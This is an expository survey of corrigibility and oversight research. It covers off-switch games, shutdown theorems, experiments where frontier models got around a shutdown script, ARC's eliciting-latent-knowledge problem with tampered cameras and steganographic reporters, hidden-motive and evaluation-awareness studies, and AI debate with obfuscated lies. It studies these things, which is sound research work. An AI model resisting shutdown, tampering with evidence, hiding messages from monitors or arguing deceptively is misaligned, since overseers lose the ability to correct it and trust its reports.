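Soares and colleagues had already doubted that uncertainty about values would be enough to make a system accept correction. They imagined a system that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure only about what produces it. It would try to find out whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

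*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) turns this worry into a series of small games. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general theory behind the off-switch game.) In the first of the series, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, and only the human knows which. In one game out of ten, a sign error in the code makes the robot value the bad outcome at +54. The faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the human recommends, because it expects at least 2 either way. This loses 50 in 5% of games, or 2.5 per game on average. No game can earn more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever instructions they give.

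Adding an off switch changes nothing, since the faulty robot ignores it for the same reason. Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown command raises the human's average to 0.9, but only until the robot finds a way around the place where the command works. Carey then tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward accomplishes nothing, because it makes even the working robot shut down. A simple indifference reward works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off.

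The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's values are correct, so these games do not refute it. One could restrict the claim to such robots, but this exception-barring would exclude the cases where people most need an off switch because something else in the system has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, and that works even if the rest of the code contains serious errors.

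The human may also lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe a person who wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

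| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person does best by refusing on version 1.0 and agreeing on version 2.0, which earns (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

So an assistant that shares a perfectly rational person's interests may still bypass that person half the time, and the person benefits. This refutes the idea that a helpful enough AI will always defer to a rational human. It also shows that helping someone is different from accepting their control, though the original game made the two easy to confuse.

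If the assistant could report which code it has, it could always wait, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues construct other games in which the AI defers less after the human learns more, or after the two gain a limited way to communicate.

### Theorems and proposals since 2024

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) returns to agents that are not trying to work out what a human wants. Thornley looks for one that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Three theorems suggest that this is hard. The first, as set out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), assumes among other things that the agent has transitive preferences (if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C), plans by predicting its own later choices, and does not mind manipulating the button in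 itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one, and will cause the press if it has the opposite preference. *The shutdown problem* adds that more patient agents will give up more to manipulate the button.

The theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference either way. Thornley therefore proposes agents that have preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers a good five-minute history to a bad one, but has no preference between a five-minute history and a ten-minute one.

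Lacking a preference is different from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one offers an extra pound, but someone who cannot rank a career in music against one in law may still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a pound. Similarly, if an agent lacked a preference about how long it runs, nobody would have to recalculate its compensation whenever its prospects changed. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines such gaps in an agent's preferences with the off-switch game's uncertainty about human values.

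Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others tested the proposal in gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves from square to square and collects coins. Stepping on a certain square makes the game longer. They trained agents to score well on two measures. *Neutrality* is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each possible game length. *Usefulness* is the number of coins the agent collects divided by the most it could have collected in a game of that length, averaged over the lengths it chooses. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both.

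Thorstad objects to how much the neutral agent gives up. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long one offers a hundred. The neutral agent picks each length half the time and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent picks the long game and collects 100. Yet both get a perfect score on the usefulness measure of Cullen and colleagues, who acknowledge that it differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Part of the loss is deliberate, because an agent that will not manipulate people to stay on gives up whatever it could have achieved by manipulating them. But the agent also gives up the long game when its users would want it.

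*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of the 2015 requirements in every environment of a class that includes those where the agent can tamper with its reward and where the reward wrongly counts disasters as good. Nayebi instead uses five separate scores: for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The task score has so little weight that doing the task well cannot make up for a safety violation.

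Nayebi proves that the best policy in a single-round game is always to wait and tell the truth. This is not very surprising, because the score with the most weight gives +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or shutting down. The difficulty is then to measure things like truthfulness and impact accurately, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine learning problem.

The theorem for many rounds is more ambitious, allowing for errors in the scores and for agents that create other agents, but its conditions are very restrictive. Let γ be the value today of one unit of reward in the next round. One safety margin, which is no larger than the weight *w* on avoiding irreversible effects, must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum of weights that is itself greater than 4*w*. So 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1, which requires γ to be below 1/9. The guarantee therefore covers only agents that care very little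 about the future, which Thornley's result about patience already suggests are the easiest to shut down. With γ this low, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds also multiplies errors by more than 400 million.

MIRI still considers the problem unsolved. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from MIRI's online material for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the simplest version as a button that switches an AI from one utility function, U1, to another, U2. A programmer might suggest swapping the two with a few lines of code. But an AI that reads its own documentation while still pursuing U1 will foresee the swap, which is a loss by the standard of U1.

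Raemon (2025), in *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, recalls that MIRI tried hard to solve the problem and brought in some very able people. Their failure is evidence that the problem is hard to solve for agents that maximise expected utility, but weaker evidence about other designs. Soares and colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

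### Do trained models behave like these agents?

Thorstad doubts that the theorems apply to the systems people train. Thornley's first theorem describes what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to shut down. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has picked up, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an urgent request to shut down gives an AI evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an AI that cares about people's wishes has a further reason to comply.

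This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a prediction. But it assumes that the AI interprets the request correctly and cares about it, and Carey's faulty robot does not. The disagreement is about how often training produces something like that robot, and none of these games can settle that question.

Some theorists have tried to include training in the model. In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in the training situations. They then described a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to carry on, in which most of these functions favour carrying on. Thorstad rejects the assumption. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if none appeared in training, because it has learned something about theft. *Instrumental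 convergence and power-seeking* (2026) criticises an earlier theorem on similar grounds, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values tells us little about what it will do with the values it has.

Experiments on language models now provide some direct evidence. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Instructing the models to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over everything else lowered its rate to 2%.

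Researchers at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them after the shutdown. An agent trying to survive to pursue a long-term goal should have resisted more. In this task, unclear instructions explain the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation does.

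The evidence is still narrow. The task was harmless, and Thorstad warns against drawing broad conclusions in either direction from one study. *ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a way to turn any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, which should make it easier to test many more situations. But a model that resists only until someone explains what they want is like the working robot in Carey's games. Testing the off switch for its intended purpose would require a model whose goals had gone wrong, and the maths experiment wasn't designed to produce one.

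## The diamond in the vault: research as a search for counterexamples

An off switch only helps someone who can tell when to press it. A capable AI system may carry out plans that people cannot understand, and it may be able to change the evidence they rely on, such as camera footage. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report published by ARC, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train such a system to tell people what it knows. The report also demonstrates a research method in which one side proposes a solution and the other looks for a case that defeats it.

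### The vault and the camera

The example is a diamond in a "SmartVault", a building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera, but the machinery is too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system operates it. The core of the system is a *predictor*, which takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video people would like best.

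Some sequences produce a good video without protecting the diamond, for example by swapping it for a fake or feeding the camera a recording. Installing more cameras helps only until the search finds a plan that fools them all.

But the predictor could hardly predict what the camera will show after the tampering unless its calculations reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They propose adding a second output, the *reporter*, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly.

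### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious method is to train the reporter on easy cases and hope that it stays honest on hard ones. In the easy cases, a weak AI operates the vault and people understand everything it does, so they can label each case with the right answer.

To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues imagine that the predictor and the people both reason with *Bayes nets*. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows that show which depend directly on which, with probabilities describing each dependence. Inference means using the known values of some variables to calculate how likely each value of the others is.

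Suppose a person's net has three variables: whether the diamond is there, whether someone has faked the video, and what the video shows. The person thinks thieves succeed in 10% of attempts and fake the video in 1% of successful thefts. The video shows a diamond if the diamond is there (90%) or if a thief has taken it and faked the video (0.1%). After seeing a diamond in the video, the person gives theft a probability of 0.1/90.1, or about 0.1%. The predictor's net may have far more variables, including the state of every wire in the camera, and may put the probability of theft in the same case at 99%.

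The reporter could work in two ways. A *direct translator* finds the parts of the predictor's net that correspond to the diamond and translates their values into human terms. For example, if the net records what is at every point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond. A *human simulator* takes only the video and the actions from the predictor and answers with what a person would conclude from them. The table shows how each would answer "Is the diamond still in the room?"

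| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: a trapdoor stops the robber | diamond | yes | yes |
| Training: the robber takes the diamond in full view | empty pedestal | no | no |
| Training: the robber hangs a photograph in front of the camera | photograph with visible edges | no | no |
| Later: tampering that no person could notice | diamond | no | yes |

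Both reporters are right in every training case, so they get the same score. If the labelers ever make a mistake, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistake. Christiano and colleagues say they have no argument that training wouldn't produce the human simulator, but they do not claim that it would.

### The builder and the breaker

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* treats the search for a better method as a game. A *builder* proposes a way of training the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which that method produces a bad reporter. The builder may reply that this world is inconsistent, or that training would find the good reporter. If neither reply works, the builder needs a new method. The researchers hope to find either a method that nobody can break or a single case that defeats every method anyone can think of.

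The breaker has to show that the system understands the question, that its answer is clearly wrong, and that it knows better. A system that predicts the camera will show a diamond because it is about to install a convincing fake meets all three conditions. Christiano and colleagues do not define "knows", and they leave borderline cases aside. Leaving those cases aside is exception-barring, but they do it openly, and it lets them work on the problem without first settling a philosophical argument.

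The builder next proposes having a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. The operator, who knows what really happened, labels the data. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives a wrong answer, and training corrects it.

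The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks for all hundred weaknesses. This reporter gets every training case right but fails when the AI exploits something no person knows about, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory.

If the problem is that people don't know enough, AI assistants could run experiments and explain the results to them. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that methods such as AI debate would make these assistants honest. In their counterexample, gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors, may produce some kinds of knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. For example, training a model to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a particular protein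 folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a method that takes only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system. Within that limit, the assistants may not be able to teach people everything the predictor has learned.

The builder then proposes to skip the explanations. A computer would search for the changes to the human Bayes net that most improve people's predictions of the videos, and people would adopt the resulting net. But that net may have no variable for "diamond" or "robber". If it describes only atoms, people could use it to predict every pixel and still not know which arrangements of atoms amount to a diamond in a room.

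At this point better data no longer helps, because people have no way to label it. The remaining task, which Christiano and colleagues call *ontology identification*, is to work out which parts of the predictor's model correspond to the things people care about. They use atoms as a clear illustration but think such a tidy mismatch unlikely. They worry more about networks whose concepts are messy and different from human ones without being more or less detailed. They could not say whether ontology identification made up 50% of the remaining difficulty or 5%.

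### Penalties for suspicious reporters

Good and bad reporters can behave identically in training, so the builder looks for differences in how they work internally. Training can then penalise a feature that human simulators have but direct translators don't. The report discusses five such penalties.

| Penalise a reporter that | Reason for hope | Case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| is complex | A simulator needs a whole model of human thinking, a translator only a dictionary | The predictor's net is so large that the dictionary is longer than the model |
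| computes for a long time | A simulator has to redo a person's reasoning for every question | The human reasoning is easy, and translating from a huge net is slow |
| relies on late steps of the prediction | A simulator needs the finished video | What people will believe is settled before what is true |
| works with many different predictors | A simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | The simulator checks that it has the expected predictor and otherwise talks nonsense |
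| is inconsistent across cases | A simulator treats each case separately | The simulator learns to pass every consistency check that people can apply |

The third penalty depends on the order in which the predictor works things out. A translator can stop once the predictor has established that the robber took the diamond. A simulator has to wait for the rest of the video, in case a fake screen tears and reveals the theft. Suppose, however, that a skilled robber first tampers with the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the tampering succeeds, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the robber will take it. A reporter can then finish sooner than the translator by stopping as soon as it can establish either the truth or what people will believe. In this case, it answers that the diamond is safe.

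Each penalty would work under some condition, such as translating being simpler than simulating. The teacher in Lakatos's dialogue would make the condition part of the theorem. ARC instead rejects the method, because nobody can guarantee that a future network will meet the condition.

### The 2022 prize

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered $5,000 to $50,000 for new proposals. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning method to survive every counterexample so far, so that the breaker would need a new one. For example, the method had to handle a predictor whose net is enormous but has a very short description. A model of physics could be like this, because its countless atoms all obey the same few laws.

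*ELK prize results*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), reports 197 proposals. ARC gave 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, worth $274,000 in all. Some entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

The largest family of winning proposals starts from two cases with the same video, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone. A direct translator answers differently in the two cases, while a human simulator gives the same answer. One could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state even when the video stays the same. But a human simulator can earn this reward by using the predictor's state to randomize its answers wherever a person would be unsure.

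To prevent this, the proposals reward the reporter for giving *useful* answers. A second AI uses the answers to guess the numbers inside the predictor, and the reporter's reward is higher when the guess is better. Honest answers help more than random ones because they describe what the predictor has worked out.

The breaker's counterexample is *steganography*, hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. The reporter could signal to the second AI by varying its wording without changing the meaning. If it may answer only yes or no, it can still signal through its answers to questions that people cannot check. Suppose the true answer to such a question is yes 99 times in 100. An honest answer then carries only about 0.08 bits of information on average, because it is nearly always yes. A code that uses yes and no equally often carries one bit per answer, about twelve times as much, so the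 dishonest reporter is more useful to the second AI.

Many proposals tried to stop this by removing differences in wording and checking the answers against one another. A reporter might still hide its message in answers about facts that neither the video nor its other answers settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People can avoid asking about the moon, but wherever they think tampering is possible, the video also leaves relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone has tampered. The reporter could use even that answer as part of its code. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that a reporter could always do this efficiently. It counted the possibility as a new pessimistic assumption, so these proposals won prizes.

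Sam Marks won a prize for a different idea, requiring continuity. A robber covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in the room. Putting up the screen takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. Suppose the tenth attempt, at about two thousandths of a second, is the first to fit between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both. A human simulator gives the answer "gone" for the first nine attempts and "safe" for the tenth. Training could therefore penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed.

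This works only if similar internal states represent similar situations. Suppose the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences. "The diamond is in the room" and "The diamond is not in the room" differ by one word, so the direct translator's answer must change sharply between them. The human simulator uses only the video. If the robber has faked it, the video is the same in both cases, so the simulator's answer doesn't change, and the penalty favours it even though the direct translator is the reporter we want.

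One could try to make the predictor use a smoother representation, in which small changes now lead to small changes later. But a ball rolling up a hill can go over the top instead of rolling back because of a tiny increase in speed. The Alignment Research Center found no definition of continuity that avoided such problems.

Another family of proposals builds on the hope, common among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest while it is simple will stay honest as it grows, because each change is small. ARC's counterexample is a predictor that begins to model the world in a second, quite different way. Even if the predictor barely uses the new model at first, a direct translator has to learn to translate it from scratch. Simulating a human for that part may be easier, so the reporter could end up honest about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

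### The case for assuming the worst

These rounds follow the *worst-case standard*, under which one plausible failure is enough to reject a method, however unlikely that failure is. In *My research methodology*, Christiano (2021) defends it mainly as an efficient way to work. Thinking of one way a method could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice, so theorists can assess many ideas quickly. They can also use very simple cases, because a method that should work everywhere has to work in those too. The ELK report adds that a method suited to human-level systems may break down soon after systems surpass that level, before anyone can develop another.

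Christiano's failure stories can be strange, but the method includes a check for consistency. In one story, an AI predicts the world by simulating atoms. The story turned out to be inconsistent, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains that computer. Christiano then changed the story so that the AI reasons at a coarser level that is still unfamiliar to people, and the original difficulty returned.

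Many people object that real networks do not think in such tidy ways. Christiano replies that powerful networks will probably take some steps that resemble logical deduction or inference in a Bayes net, along with much else. No alignment method he has seen works *because* a network is messy, so there is little reason to trust a method on complex thinking if it fails on simple thinking. This reply is strong when a method has to work for every part of a network, since extra complexity only adds parts that might cause problems, but it is weaker when one well-behaved part would be enough. Christiano agrees that a bigger and messier network is more likely to contain such a part, and ARC accepts that it may miss methods that rely on one.

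Another objection is that training is not adversarial. According to *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, it makes sense to expect the worst from an AI that is already working against its developers, because it will look for any loophole they leave. Gradient descent does not look for unsafe networks, so if half the networks it might find are safe, the chance of getting a safe one is about 50%. The essay still defends the kind of worst-case assumptions used in cryptography, since a code that keeps messages secret even if all of them are intercepted will also work if none are.

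This objection limits what the breaker's cases can establish. The human simulator refutes the claim that training on easy cases always produces an honest reporter, but it doesn't show how often the method would fail, which a developer choosing between two imperfect methods would need to know.

The standard also relies on the word "plausible", which nobody has defined. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Christiano writes that a story is "basically plausible until proven implausible" and that there is no need to draw the line firmly. The essay compares this approach to early cryptography, when researchers told informal stories about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security. It acknowledges that most of theoretical computer science gets through this stage quickly. Until alignment theory does, a builder and a breaker may disagree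 about who has won, much as Lakatos's pupils disagreed about what a polyhedron was. The ELK report says that such disputes are very rare in practice because the researchers stick to clear-cut cases.

### What followed the forecast

In the ELK report, ARC hoped that by the end of 2022 it would be much closer to solving the problem, or at least to understanding what makes it difficult. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. ARC could break every method the prize produced. It later turned to formal explanations of what networks do, which it considers the most promising approach to the same agenda. This outcome is consistent with the 25% forecast, but ARC's expectation of continued rapid progress looks too optimistic.

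Experiments have found that models can contain information that their written output doesn't reflect. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites an example in which a simple classifier can predict whether a model's answer is correct by reading the model's *activations*, the numbers inside it as it processes text. The confidence that the model expresses in writing is almost uninformative.

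*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into four text datasets. In each, a detector must distinguish good measurements that reflect a good outcome from those that result from tampering. It can learn from trusted cases without tampering, but has no correct answers for the rest. The paper concluded that both the detectors and the datasets had much room for improvement.

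*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of varying quality, tells the model how good each evaluator is, and then asks for the behaviour that suits an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered a similar idea among the prize entries and objected that the ideal evaluator never appears in the training data, so the model may behave badly when asked to satisfy one.

Other researchers plant a secret in a model and try to get it out. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a secret word, a coded instruction or the user's gender while denying any knowledge of it. In the most effective techniques, the researchers wrote the opening of a reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue, without looking inside it. Techniques of this kind succeeded more than 90% of the time for the instruction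 and the gender. Methods that read the model's activations also helped, but less.

In an earlier version of the experiment, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of the models only on data related to their secrets. This left unusually clear traces in the activations, which ordinary models would lack, and made methods that read activations look unrealistically effective for the secret word. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

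Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built something close to the reporter. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a film review was positive, and then tested it on models whose secret was a coded instruction or a word. It found the instruction 59% of the time, against 52% for the best earlier method that reads activations, and the word 21% of the time, against 4%.

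This is the builder's first strategy, training on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. The models' replies did not reveal the secrets, so an oracle that only simulated a person reading them would have done badly. The actual oracle's successes suggest that it was sometimes translating. But oracles are not yet reliable. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that further training on the activations of secret-keeping models can leave an oracle with blind spots for particular concepts. Researchers already use oracles on questions that matter for safety, such as whether a model believes it is being tested, which they ask one in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026).

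*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system close to the "useful answers" proposal from 2022. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and another copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not require the description to be true or even readable.

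As the breaker had predicted, the descriptions in some early runs degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this by first training the model to write ordinary summaries. They then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably did not depend on a code in the exact wording. The researchers still think a code would probably emerge under enough pressure from training. The danger in the counterexample was real, but a remedy that would fail the worst-case standard has worked so far.

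The paraphrase test does not rule out the harder kind of steganography, in which the choice of claims encodes the message, because a good paraphrase keeps the claims. The descriptions contain many false statements, and deleting a false statement related to the text damages the reconstruction more than deleting an unrelated one. An innocent explanation is that naming the wrong king of the right dynasty still conveys the topic. Even so, a description can be useful to the second model without being true.

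The method has nevertheless produced useful results. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a model trained to have a hidden motive. Automated investigators using the method's descriptions identified the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% using other tools. The descriptions also indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Anthropic calls the hidden-motive exercise a toy model and interprets its results cautiously.

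Nobody can check such a suspicion directly, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked indirectly by rewriting test prompts to look more realistic, and the signs of suspicion tended to decrease. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an outside test of the method, does not classify even an implausible description as false, because it might still accurately describe what the model is computing.

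In these experiments on language models, the hidden fact is usually something people can state in a few words, such as a secret word or a suspicion of being tested. This makes the results easier to check, but it leaves out the case where the AI's knowledge does not correspond to any concept people already have. The builder's attempts to improve the data failed in that case.

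## AI debate and arguments too large to check

In the vault game, the researchers assumed for the sake of argument that methods such as AI debate would make AI assistants honest. Whether debate can do this is a separate question. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them said the most useful true things, and that system wins.

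Suppose a judge asks two AI debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge now has to assess one claim about passports instead of comparing every destination in the world. The possible arguments form an enormous tree, but a debate follows a single path through it. Developers need the debate only during training, to decide which answers to reward. Irving and colleagues based their hopes for debate on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

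### Counting primes by halves

One example is counting prime numbers. There are six primes up to 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly says four for 1 to 8, she must claim three for 9 to 16, where there are only two. Bob points to that half, and Alice splits it again, claiming one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. Bob points to the second half. She claims one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16, and Bob again points to the second half. Alice then has to say that 15 or 16 is prime, which the judge can easily check. For numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, the debate takes only a hundred halvings.

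Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. A judge who just checks one system's answer can handle only the much smaller class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify.

The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Bob has to know the true number of primes in each half, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes up to 2ⁿ takes about 2^(n/2) steps. They called the theorem an analogy and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

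### Debates between people

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on tests with human debaters and judges. The questions were physics problems, such as ones about icebergs or a train on a circular track. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but got at least one easier physics question wrong, so the problems were hard for them. In each round the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and the next round dealt with one of the disputed claims.

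At first, dishonest debaters benefited from vague language because they could decide later what they had meant. A new rule let the opponent question the speaker's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. But Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for *obfuscated arguments*. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which.

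Their recipe is easiest to follow in logic. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Since F is false, exactly one of these is false, but nobody can tell which without finding out whether A is true. Alice can then split either claim, call it X, by picking another uncertain statement Y and claiming both "if Y, then X" and "if that conditional is true, then X". If X is true, so are both new claims, and if X is false, exactly one of them is false. After ten rounds of splitting every claim, the argument has 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

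An honest opponent may still know that F is false. For example, a physicist who has solved many similar problems may be sure of the answer, but this experience does not settle whether A or Y is true. The physicist can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. The honest arguments in these debates were also long. Two of them had about thirty steps each, with less than half of the argument written out. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument and almost certainly in the dishonest one too.

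The 2018 theorem still holds, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the false step. The counterexample contradicts the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only two kinds of argument: those small enough for the debaters to search through for a flaw, and those robust enough to be wrong only if they contain many flaws. Others had already pointed out that perfect play might be too hard to compute. The new finding was how often people could exploit this in ordinary language.

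### Searching for a factor

Barnes and Christiano also give a version about the factors of a large number. The example is easier to follow with a small number, such as 8,633. If an odd number *p* is prime, dividing 2^(p−1) by *p* leaves a remainder of 1. For 8,633 the remainder is 7,020, so 8,633 is not prime. The calculation takes only thirteen squarings and a few doublings, and it does not reveal a factor.

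Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime. A composite number must have a factor between 2 and its square root, which here is about 92.9, so she claims that there is no factor from 2 to 47 and none from 48 to 92. Bob knows that one of these claims is false, but to object to the right one he has to know which range contains a factor. Here he can try every candidate until he finds 89.

Bob cannot do this for RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can quickly show that it is not prime, but there are about 2¹⁰²⁴ candidates for the smaller factor, so Alice can keep halving the range for about a thousand rounds. Choosing the right half every time would amount to factoring the number, and nobody has published an efficient way to do that. If Bob guesses, he almost certainly ends up at a number that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

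Barnes and Christiano do not think this particular example would defeat debate. Bob might convince the judge that mistakes in a proof about prime numbers are much easier to find than factors, so failing to find a mistake is better evidence than failing to find a factor. But they knew of no such difference between the honest and dishonest physics arguments.

### The prover and the estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a human could judge, so they lose the advantage of following only one path through it.

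The same three researchers then proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the flaw. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice is the *prover*, who breaks claims into parts, and Bob is the *estimator*, who says how likely each part is to be true. Alice starts by answering the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

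1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. The protocol uses these probabilities to pick "true" or "false" for each subclaim at random, and works out what this implies for the current claim.
4. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
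5. Alice chooses one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the random draw. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Alice also receives a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's first estimate.

Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number is prime and divides the possible factors into ten ranges, one of which contains a factor. Neither she nor Bob, the other debater, knows which. Bob says that the number has no chance of being prime, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 90% chance of containing none. Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the range contains no factor and she gains 0.1. Otherwise she loses 0.9, so on average her lie earns her nothing, even though Bob never found the factor.

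The theorem has two parts. Let *d* be the depth of the debate and ρ a number that measures how fragile the argument is. If Alice can answer every subquestion correctly and her argument is stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average earnings to

(fraction of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + a small error.

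With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, for example, an honest Alice earns at least 1/4,096. If she answers only 80% of questions correctly, she earns at most 0.8/4,096 plus the error. If the error is small enough, she therefore earns more by always being honest.

Bob's strategy needs computing power comparable to Alice's only in a loose sense. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. The proof uses the true answers to construct the strategy, so it shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one.

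### Stable and unstable arguments

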